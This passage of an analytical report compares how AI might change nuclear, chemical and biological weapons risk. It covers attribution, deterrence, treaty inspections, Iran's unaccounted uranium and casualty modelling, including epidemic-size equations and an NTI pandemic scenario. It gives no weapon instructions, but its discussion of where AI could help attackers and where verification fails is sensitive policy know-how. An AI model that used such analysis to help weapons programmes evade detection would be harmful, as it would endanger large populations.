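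Finding those responsible took longer in Syria. The OPCW set up a team in 2018 to identify those behind chemical attacks, and in 2020 it held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Prosecution had to wait until the government fell. According to Arab News, 18 suspects were in custody by October 2026.

The FBI investigated the anthrax letters of 2001 for more than eight years. It first focused on a scientist whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars in a settlement. Genetic analysis then pointed to a flask of spores at a US Army laboratory. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked there, had sent the letters, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. An independent scientific panel found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters had come from.

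This case was easy in one respect, because the attacker stated in the letters that they contained anthrax. When an outbreak looks natural, investigators must first work out that it was an attack. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned of the attack about a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers.

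Accidents can pose a similar problem. Independent scientists could not rule out the official story that contaminated meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk until the 1990s, when they mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military site. An epidemic that spreads between people would be even harder to trace, because by the time doctors recognised it, most patients would have caught it from someone who had nothing to do with its origin. More than five years after Covid-19 appeared, experts still disagreed about where it came from.

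All this matters for deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the threat of punishment. In simple terms:

**Expected punishment = chance of being traced × chance of punishment once traced × severity of the punishment.**

A government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being traced faces nine times the expected punishment it would at 10 percent. Harsher punishment can't easily make up for a low chance of being traced, because leaders are reluctant to retaliate on weak evidence, and after years of investigation the political will to act may be gone. An attacker may also hope that someone else gets the blame. After Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Matsumoto, the Japanese police suspected a local resident who had reported the poisoning, and nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway.

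By this reasoning, deterrence should work best against a state that considers giving fissile material to terrorists, because the material might be traced back to that state, and worst against someone who plans to start an epidemic that looks natural. But the risk of being traced deters only people who fear the consequences, and a group that wants the world to end may not fear them.

### What AI changes on each side

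AI can help detect weapons programmes and attackers. Allison and Herzog describe software that searches satellite images for suspicious sites and combines trade, shipping and financial records to find illicit purchases. The body preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring. In biology, researchers have trained models to predict which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA, and similar methods could help health agencies notice an unusual outbreak sooner.

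All these tools depend on data. A laboratory that has never published a genetic sequence will be missing from the training set, and a natural strain has no signs of engineering to detect. Too few secret plants have been confirmed to train satellite analysis well, and there are hundreds of thousands of ordinary industrial sites, so many of the alarms would be false. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting on a false one.

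AI can also make programmes harder to find. If it replaces some specialists, fewer people know the secret, and such people have often been the ones who exposed past programmes. Better simulation could reduce the need for tests that others might observe. Forged documents and images could waste inspectors' time, and false stories after an outbreak could delay agreement on its cause. On the other hand, using a commercial AI model creates new evidence. Anthropic found its biology cases by examining how people used Claude, which it could not have done if those people had run a model on their own computers.

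Allison and Herzog think that people hiding a nuclear programme and people looking for one will improve at different speeds, and they build a formal model on that idea. Companies improve general AI tools continuously because customers pay for them. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a failure. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to stronger inspections. Their concern is reasonable, but even a programme with fewer staff would need a plant that outsiders might notice.

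Speed may matter as much as secrecy. Suppose that other governments have a 15 percent chance of discovering a nuclear programme in any given year, whatever stage it has reached. The chance that it escapes discovery is:

**Chance of escaping = (1 − yearly chance of discovery) ^ number of years.**

With a 15 percent chance of discovery each year, a ten-year programme would escape discovery about 20 percent of the time. If AI cut the work to seven years, that figure would rise to about 32 percent, even though the programme was no better hidden. If AI also raised the yearly chance of discovery to 20 percent, the figure would fall to about 21 percent, nearly cancelling the gain from the shorter programme.

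By comparison, a small group might need a year to prepare a biological attack and have a 5 percent chance of discovery in that year. It would already escape discovery 95 percent of the time, and halving its preparation time would raise this only to about 97 percent. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even so, the usual argument from visibility seems incomplete. Nuclear weapons are a smaller risk without AI because programmes are hard to hide, but for the same reason AI could do more to help a programme escape discovery. Better concealment would add little to a biological plot that was already unlikely to be noticed, and better detection could make more difference to it.

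## Comparing the treaties and inspections

The chance of finding a secret programme depends partly on whether anyone has a legal right to look for it. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons each have their own treaty with nearly universal membership. The three treaties give inspectors very different powers.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), which promise to pursue disarmament, and it forbids the other members to acquire nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, ban those weapons for all members.

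| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 191 | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Main absentees | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Egypt and North Korea never signed; Israel signed but has not ratified | Israel never signed; Egypt signed but has not ratified |
| What is banned | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five; civilian enrichment is legal | Developing, making, stockpiling or using the weapons | Developing, making or stockpiling the weapons; a 1925 treaty covers use |
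| Who inspects | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody |
| Surprise inspections | Yes, mainly in states that accept the Additional Protocol | Allowed, but no member has ever requested one | No |
| Staff and yearly budget | About 2,500 staff in the whole agency; about €160 million for inspection work | About 500 staff; about €85 million | Four staff; about $2 million |
| What happens to violators | The IAEA can report them to the Security Council | They can lose voting rights, and members can refer them to the United Nations | Members can complain to the Security Council |

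The staff and budget figures are rounded. The membership figure for the nuclear treaty comes from the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That figure includes North Korea because the other members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

### How nuclear inspections work

A non-nuclear member of the NPT has to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors then check the accounts in much the same way as auditors check a company's stock. The basic sum is:

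**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.**

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20, ships out 30 and has 89 at the end, 1 kilogram is missing. Small differences are normal because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes, but a large difference needs an explanation. Cameras and seals help inspectors notice if someone moves material between visits.

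This method works only for material that a state has declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors can usually visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but North Korea refused one in 1993.

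The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, 144 of which also had Additional Protocols. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both the Protocol and a comprehensive agreement. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. In June 2026, the EU (2026) again reported 75 states with the full conclusion, with evaluations continuing for 63 others. The IAEA's strongest assurance therefore covers well under half the treaty's members, though an unfinished evaluation is not evidence of cheating.

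### Chemical inspections

The OPCW's first task was to watch members destroy the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. This suited inspectors well, and the destruction ended in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects industrial plants, and in a normal year it plans about 240 visits among the nearly 5,000 plants it may inspect. Many plants can therefore go years without a visit, although inspectors visit the riskiest ones more often.

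Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. This is the strongest inspection power in any of the three treaties, but no government has used it. A government that did would risk a counter-accusation, and embarrassment if inspectors found nothing.

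Punishment has also been limited. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined, when many of the weapons it had failed to declare were still hidden.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends on intended use, so a new poison designed with AI would be just as illegal as sarin. But routine inspections and trade controls rely heavily on lists of named chemicals, and a new compound would not be on them. Members added the Novichok agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisoning.

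### Why biology is harder to inspect

Nuclear material accounting depends on the fact that uranium and plutonium do not multiply. If inspectors know how much a state has and how much it can make, they can calculate the maximum number of weapons it could build. Living agents, however, can be regrown, so a state could destroy all but one small vial of its stock before an inspection and grow more later. Even with a perfect count on the day of a visit, inspectors could not calculate the maximum the state could have a few weeks later.

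Biological weapons are also harder for inspectors to find because the quantities are small. The OPCW could measure chemical arsenals in tonnes, which need bulky storage, but a dangerous biological agent may fit in an ordinary laboratory freezer. No inspectorate could search every freezer in a large country.

Inspectors could learn little from equipment, because the tanks that grow microbes for vaccines, enzymes or food could also grow them for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, rather than particular microbes or machines. This wording covers anything that AI might help to design, but inspectors would have to judge a laboratory's purpose, and a state can describe offensive research as work on vaccines or defence.

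Verification can still help. Checks on imports helped to expose Iraq's programme, and regular visits would make a large programme harder to run. Inspectors could compare a plant's staff, records and purchases with its stated purpose. Visits would be much less useful against a small programme, and almost useless against one person in a rented room.

In the 1990s, governments tried to write an inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention still relies on members exchanging annual reports about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and only about half the members submit one. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but they are not a permanent inspectorate.

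### Controls on trade and on terrorists

The treaties mainly bind governments. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from non-state actors. A committee with a small group of experts follows states' progress but cannot inspect anything. Some governments have strict laws and active police, while others have done little.

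Exporting countries also coordinate what they sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, has slightly fewer members and does not include Russia or China. Both groups are informal, so each government decides which sales to license and how to punish companies that break the rules.

Export controls cover some technical information as well as goods, but they usually exempt anything already public. An AI model that explains published science may therefore help a buyer without anyone breaking an export rule. The buyer still needs the equipment, so the controls matter most where that equipment is specialised. A centrifuge for enriching uranium is much easier to recognise as suspicious than a tank for growing microbes.

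### The nuclear treaty in 2026

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three had never failed in a row before.

Disagreement over Iran was a major reason the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was stymied. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted that the text say Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on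 nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war over Iran and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament.

The conference's failure did not change any state's legal duties or stop inspections, which rest on separate agreements between the IAEA and each state. However, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for a promise of disarmament, and over time they may resist stronger ones if they think the nuclear powers have broken that promise. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) considers support for the treaty strong in words but weak in follow-through.

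### Iran's missing uranium

Events in Iran have done more direct damage, because inspectors have lost track of material that could be used in weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board, a group of 35 governments, found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from the country.

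The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran agreed to procedures for resuming inspections in September 2025 but cancelled the agreement in November. Inspectors did return to many of the undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and stopped their work again. By early June they had carried out one inspection, at the Bushehr power station, which is one of 22 declared facilities (IAEA, 2026).

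The largest gap is still the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. The IAEA had verified almost all of it before the first attacks but can no longer account for it. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant that Iran has declared.

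The IAEA estimates that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. This is somewhat reassuring about the known plants, but satellites cannot show how many containers are underground or rule out work at a place nobody is watching.

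On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The council imposed a series of sanctions after a similar report in 2006. It is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

By November the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days after that report, an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met.

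Iran could also leave the NPT with only three months' notice. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026) reports that withdrawal bills are before Iran's parliament, and that a senior member said it could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave. A day later, the foreign ministry said that it knew of no such decision and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

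### New talks on biological weapons

In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including by looking again at verification. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In December 2024 it nearly agreed on two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to coordinate assistance, neither of which would have carried out inspections. Members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not agree on a verification system by then. The next full review of the convention is due by the end of 2027.

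In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. This was a notable change, since the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, but the speech did not explain how the system would work.

AI could plausibly combine scientific papers, purchases, company records and genetic data to identify laboratories whose activities do not fit their stated purpose. This could make a small inspectorate much more efficient by helping it decide where to look, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Without a right to enter a suspicious laboratory, other countries could only accuse its government, which could deny the accusation.

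Governments would also have to agree on who ran the system and what data went into it. Few would accept an accusation based on a rival's model if they could not examine the model, but publishing all its methods would help cheats evade detection. AI verification therefore looks more useful as an addition to declarations and visits than as a replacement.

### Does a strong treaty mean a low risk from AI?

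The nuclear regime (the treaty and the system that enforces it) is the strongest of the three. Unless it controls a step that AI does not help with, however, its strength does not show that AI adds least to nuclear risk. Inspecting one step offers little protection if an actor has already passed it and AI speeds up the rest.

The argument is strongest for a state that still has to make fissile material. Production requires plants that inspectors can visit and equipment that exporters can refuse to sell, and the specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected AI to give only limited help with enrichment. The protection is stronger where the Additional Protocol applies, because the state would probably build a secret plant rather than misuse a declared one, and the Protocol gives inspectors more ways to detect secret plants.

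The conclusion still holds for terrorists, but treaty inspections are only part of the reason. IAEA inspectors check whether governments divert material, while protection against thieves comes mainly from the guards, barriers and computer security that each country provides. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that AI developers and nuclear security experts expected AI to help attackers mostly with choosing a target and planning. Some doubted how much the newest models added. An attacker would probably still need physical access to the best-protected sites, which AI cannot supply, but AI could help with other parts of obtaining the material.

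The argument is weakest for a latent state that already has highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Such a state mostly has weapon design and assembly left to do, which are hard to detect and are the tasks AI is most likely to help with. Design work on a computer uses no nuclear material, so it largely doesn't show up in the material accounts that inspectors check.

Inspectors can still notice if the material disappears. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of this kind of material within about a month, provided it is not in used fuel. The warning is useful only if other governments have time to act on it:

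**Time to respond = time the state still needs to finish a weapon − time inspectors take to notice.**

AI and poor access for inspectors are more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state needs 12 months to turn its stock into a weapon and inspectors notice after one month. Other governments then have 11 months to respond. If AI shortens the work to eight months, they have seven, even though the inspections are as good as before. If inspectors also lose access and don't notice the work for six months, other governments have only two months to respond.

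The erosion of inspections therefore weakens the case for the low ranking for some states. In the earlier worked example, AI added 0.085 to an enriching state's chance of technical success. If there is a 20 percent chance that nobody stops the state, AI adds 0.017 to its overall chance of getting a weapon. If weaker inspections raise that 20 percent to 40 percent, AI's contribution doubles to 0.034, even though the model is no more capable. The risk without AI doubles too, so much of the new danger would come from the weaker inspections.

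One country's missing stock would not have this effect on every state, and most NPT members remain under inspection. The larger worry is that other states would follow its example. Allison and Herzog argue that a successful challenge to a strong detection system could weaken its power to deter, leading more states to try for weapons. If Iran kept its uranium hidden and faced no penalty, a neighbour might decide to build up its own capacity. So far this is only a possibility, since no other member has announced that it is leaving the treaty.

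The ranking changes much less for groups and individuals. To get nuclear material, they still have to get past the guards at a site, unless disorder in a country such as Iran puts some within their reach. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, so it has no comparable barrier that could weaken.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but this does not prove that AI adds a great deal of biological risk. A lack of laboratory skill can stop attackers whom inspectors would never meet, and national controls on dangerous microbes and DNA orders may stop others. If AI helps attackers overcome these barriers, however, the treaty offers few other safeguards.

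## Comparing the harm each weapon could do

The last factor in the expected-harm formula is the harm a successful attack does. It can outweigh all the others, because estimates range from no deaths to tens of millions for a single attack, and reach billions for a large nuclear war.

### What the weapons have done so far

Nuclear weapons have struck two cities, both in August 1945. About 350,000 people were in Hiroshima when the bomb fell, and the City of Hiroshima estimates that roughly 140,000 had died by the end of the year. Tanaka reports in *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll* that the city had confirmed 88,978 deaths in that period, about two-fifths of them after the first day. The Nagasaki bomb killed between 45,000 and 75,000 people in the immediate aftermath, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nagasaki — 71 years later* (2016).

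The worst chemical attacks have killed thousands. According to Human Rights Watch, Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja on 16 March 1988 killed 3,200 to 5,000 people. The group lists 40 chemical attacks or series of attacks on Iraqi Kurds in 1987 and 1988, and only two besides Halabja have a recorded toll above 100, although the toll of ten is unknown. The White House gave a preliminary figure of 1,429 dead for the sarin attack at Ghouta in 2013. The Tokyo subway attack killed at least 13. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, by the usual estimate, but the armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of it.

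Biological attacks have killed very few people in peacetime. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, the salmonella attack in Oregon killed nobody, and investigators never confirmed a victim of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks. Japan's use of plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War killed far more people. Estimates of the Chinese dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and wartime conditions make them very hard to check. The diseases also killed about 1,700 Japanese soldiers during the Zhejiang campaign.

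There have been many chemical attacks, so this record gives a fair idea of what an ordinary one does, but it is much less useful for estimating the worst that a nuclear or biological weapon could do.

### A comparison from 1993

The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress, published the best-known comparison of single attacks in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). The table shows its estimates for average weather, as reproduced in Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

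| Weapon | Area affected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin, 1,000 kg | 0.8 square km | 400–800 |
| Anthrax spores, 100 kg | 140 square km | 420,000–1,400,000 |
| Atomic bomb about the size of Hiroshima's | 7.8 square km | 23,000–80,000 |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 190 square km | 570,000–1,900,000 |

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated the area in which most people would die and multiplied it by a population density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre. It assumed that nobody was protected and that the attacker spread the sarin or anthrax very efficiently. For the nuclear weapons, it used the area where the blast would flatten wooden or unreinforced brick houses.

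The sarin figures are inconsistent. At those densities, 0.8 square kilometres would hold 2,400 to 8,000 people, six to ten times the printed death toll, so either the area or the toll is probably a misprint. Sarin ranks last in either case. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a chemical attack would need very large quantities of agent to approach the death toll of a nuclear or biological attack.

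The estimate of anthrax deaths ranges from 130,000 to 3 million, depending on the weather. Wilson quotes this range in *Biological Terrorism* and says it at least matches a hydrogen bomb, but only the upper end does. Antibiotics would also reduce the toll, since they can save people who take them early enough.

Past events suggest that the estimates are too low for the atomic bomb and too high for a typical anthrax attack. Roughly 140,000 people died at Hiroshima, well above the top of the range, partly because burns and radiation killed many people who survived the blast. No anthrax attack has killed anywhere near the estimated number, and neither did the accidental release from the Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk. The anthrax row therefore shows what a highly competent attacker might achieve, while the atomic row shows roughly what a working bomb does. An atomic bomb also destroys the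 city's buildings, which the other weapons leave standing.

### Why contagion changes the scale

A bomb or a cloud of gas harms the people within its reach. Anthrax multiplies inside each victim, but people hardly ever catch it from one another, so its toll, like that of a bomb or gas, depends on how much the attacker makes and how widely it disperses. A contagious agent multiplies in each victim and then passes to other people, and it can reach other continents this way.

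Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and about 1,000 in the tenth round of infection. An outbreak that begins with one case can grow as large as one that begins with 1,000, about ten rounds later, unless it dies out by chance first. The harm therefore depends much less on how much of the agent the attacker has than it does with sarin or anthrax.

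Contagion can cause most of the deaths in a plague attack. The National Academies cite a scenario that the World Health Organization modelled in 1970, in which an attacker releases plague over a city of five million. The release leads to 36,000 deaths, and person-to-person infection leads to another 100,000. Such estimates vary greatly with their assumptions. Wilson describes a US Justice Department exercise on plague in Denver that ended with an estimated 950 or more deaths within a week.

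Governments have had good reasons to avoid contagious weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the disease might spread too slowly to help in a battle, could come back to the attacker's own population, and might harm neutral countries or allies. For these reasons, militaries usually considered agents that were infectious but not contagious. The office added that a terrorist acting in secret might not care about these drawbacks. Groups and individuals may therefore be the actors most willing to cause an epidemic, and they are also the ones to whom AI could supply the most missing knowledge.

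### How large an epidemic could become

A standard equation gives the final size of an epidemic that nobody tries to stop. Let z be the share of the population that catches the disease before it dies out. Each of these people exposes R0 others on average, so a typical person faces R0 × z exposures over the whole epidemic. If exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0·z). That chance must equal the share of people who never catch the disease, which is 1 − z:

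**1 − z = exp(−R0·z)**

For an R0 of 2, z is about 0.8, because exp(−1.6) is about 0.2. In a world of 8 billion people, that means about 6.4 billion infections. If the disease kills 1 percent of those it infects, about 64 million people die.

| R0 | Share infected | Deaths at 1% lethality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 25 million |
| 1.5 | 58% | 47 million |
| 2 | 80% | 64 million |
| 3 | 94% | 75 million |

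These figures are closer to an upper limit for each pair of assumptions than to a prediction. People who hear of a deadly disease avoid each other, wear masks and stay at home. If they reduced transmission by 40 percent throughout the epidemic, an R0 of 2 would in effect become 1.2, and deaths would fall from 64 million to 25 million. If instead 30 percent of people were already immune, deaths would fall to about 29 million. A vaccine can also save many people if it arrives before most have caught the disease. The equation also assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but real outbreaks often spread first among the people with the most contacts and then slow down.

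Covid-19 began with an R0 of at least 2 and probably killed less than 1 percent of the people it infected. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, less than a quarter of the figure for unchecked spread.

Raising R0 from 2 to 3 adds only 11 million deaths in the table, because most people catch the disease anyway, though it also makes an outbreak harder to contain. Greater lethality could raise the toll much more, because deaths rise in proportion to it. If the disease killed 10 percent of those infected rather than 1 percent, the unchecked toll at an R0 of 2 would be 640 million, and overwhelmed hospitals or failing food supplies could add more. But people take stronger precautions against a disease that kills 1 in 10, and patients who quickly fall gravely ill may meet fewer people. Even natural diseases can reach this scale. The influenza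 pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people when the world's population was about a quarter of today's.

Whether someone could design a pathogen worse than natural ones is much less certain. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that engineered pandemics could be far more infectious and lethal than natural ones. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought genetic engineering was unlikely to produce agents significantly more lethal than existing ones. Biology has advanced enormously since then, which weakens that judgement, but nobody has publicly demonstrated an engineered virus of the kind 80,000 Hours fears. Two pandemic scientists who used an unrestricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra to look for new threats judged it weak at the task.

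### A scenario with 60 million deaths

The most widely reported casualty figure for an AI-assisted attack comes from an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the exercise, 14 senior officials and experts worked through a fictional pandemic set in 2026 and 2027 (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, 2025).

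In the story, a well-funded extremist group with trained virologists poses as a biotechnology start-up and uses AI design tools to alter a common respiratory virus so that it causes paralysis. By mid-July 2026 there are about 55,000 cases in 13 countries. By the time countries begin distributing a vaccine in August 2027, there have been about 857 million cases and 60 million deaths, and the toll is still rising.

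The total follows from numbers that the designers chose. They took an R0 of 2.4 from outbreaks of a related natural virus and assumed that masks and distancing would reduce it by 40 percent after 30 days. They also assumed that nobody was immune, that no treatment except a ventilator would work and that 10 percent of infections would lead to respiratory failure. Severance and colleagues make clear that the 10 percent figure was invented for the scenario, and much of the death toll depends on it. The model has about 658,000 ventilators for the whole world, and everyone with respiratory failure who doesn't get one dies. If the figure had been 1 percent, the toll would have been about a tenth as large, or smaller still because a larger share of patients could have had a ventilator.

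The model also sets worldwide vaccination at 4 million doses a day, which Severance and colleagues describe as close to the Covid-19 peak. Countries were giving more than 30 million a day in mid-2021. The low rate hardly affects the figure of 60 million deaths, because the scenario stops as vaccination starts, but it would greatly exaggerate any estimate of later deaths. An earlier NTI exercise, in 2020, ended with more than 2 billion cases and more than 50 million deaths. The death tolls are similar, but the disease in the 2020 exercise infected more than twice as many people and killed a much smaller share of them.

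The participants in the exercise found the scenario plausible enough to justify action soon, but they did not estimate how likely it was, and some stressed that materials and tacit knowledge remain serious obstacles. The 60 million deaths also do not measure AI's contribution, because the designers did not run a version in which the same virologists worked without AI, and because AI also speeds up the vaccine in the scenario.

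### From one bomb to nuclear winter

Nuclear harm covers an even wider range. The lower end is a single crude bomb set off in a city, perhaps one built by terrorists from stolen material. Judging by Hiroshima, such a bomb might kill around 100,000 people, with more deaths in a crowded modern city and far fewer if the bomb works badly.

The next level is the small arsenal of a state that has recently acquired nuclear weapons. Ten bombs of Hiroshima's size would kill 230,000 to 800,000 people by the Office of Technology Assessment's method. If each killed as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did, the total would be about 1.4 million. The toll would be higher in dense cities.

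The largest estimates are for wars that cause nuclear winter. If enough soot from burning cities rises above the rain clouds, it could block sunlight for years, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting famine. In their smallest case, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of about Hiroshima's size, about 27 million people die directly and about 255 million more lack food by the end of the second year. They estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a larger war between the same countries, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

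Critics mainly dispute how much soot would rise too high for rain to wash it out. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war and found that most of the soot stayed below that height. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little fuel to produce a firestorm. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that the climate effect depended strongly on how much fuel the cities contained. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since a firestorm followed the bombing of Hiroshima but not that of Nagasaki. The famine estimates also assume that countries stop trading food, which might be too pessimistic. Even if the critics are right about the soot, a war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people directly.

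Proliferation bears directly on the first two levels, because they involve actors that now lack nuclear weapons. A war between the United States and Russia could happen without any new nuclear state, and whether AI makes such a war more likely is a separate question from whether it spreads the weapons. However, India and Pakistan were once new nuclear states with a few bombs each, and a small arsenal built today could likewise grow enough to make a much larger regional war possible in a few decades.

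### Comparing like with like

A common mistake is to set a worst-case pandemic against a typical nuclear event. NTI's 60 million deaths are about 430 times Hiroshima's toll, which makes the nuclear risk look trivial. The opposite mistake is just as easy. Five billion deaths in a nuclear winter against five from the anthrax letters makes the biological risk look trivial instead. A fair comparison keeps to one level of severity at a time:

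| Weapon | Typical attack so far | Severe but plausible | Contested extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | A few deaths to hundreds | Thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Biological, not contagious | None to a few deaths | Thousands | Over a million |
| Biological, contagious | Few or no deaths outside wartime | Millions to tens of millions | Hundreds of millions or more |
| Nuclear, through proliferation | Tens of thousands or more, from two cases | Hundreds of thousands to a few million | Tens of millions directly, more with famine |

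The entries are rough judgements based on the record and the estimates above. In a typical attack, nuclear weapons do by far the most harm. In a severe one, a contagious agent does more harm than a small nuclear arsenal, while chemical weapons and non-contagious agents do far less than either.

The average harm across all attacks depends on how likely each of these levels is, and a rare extreme can account for most of it. If 99 of every 100 successful biological attacks killed 10 people each and the other one started an epidemic that killed 60 million, the average would be about 600,000 deaths, more than four times Hiroshima's toll. If only 1 in 1,000 started such an epidemic, the average would fall to about 60,000, less than half of Hiroshima's toll. Nobody knows the proportion well enough to rule out either case.

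Severity also changes the comparison in the earlier worked example, where AI added 0.096 to the chance that a group makes a pathogen. Righetti's central values are a 20 percent chance that a virus starts an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if it does, or 500,000 expected deaths for each virus made. AI would then add about 48,000 expected deaths per attempt, before allowing for the chance that someone stops it. If the agent is not contagious and kills 1,000 people, AI adds only about 96. For a group seeking a chemical weapon, AI adds 0.016 to the chance of success, or 16 expected deaths if an attack kills 1,000 people. For a group seeking a nuclear bomb, AI adds fewer than five expected deaths even if the bomb would kill 140,000 people, because the group is so unlikely to get fissile material. Among groups, then, AI adds far more expected deaths through biological weapons than through the other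 two mostly because some pathogens are contagious.

The estimate for the state that already enriches uranium must also include the chance that it uses its weapons, because a government that builds a bomb may never use it. No state has used one in war since 1945. If AI adds 0.085 to the state's chance of building an arsenal, and the state has a 1 percent chance of ever using that arsenal and killing 2 million people, AI adds about 1,700 expected deaths, far fewer than the 48,000 for a group with a contagious virus. But if Ouagrham-Gormley is right about hands-on skill, the group's gain from AI falls to 0.0048 and its expected deaths to about 2,400. If the state's chance of using its weapons were also 2 percent, AI would add more expected deaths in the nuclear case than in the virus case for a single attempt.

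## Judging the rankings that developers, laws and experts have published

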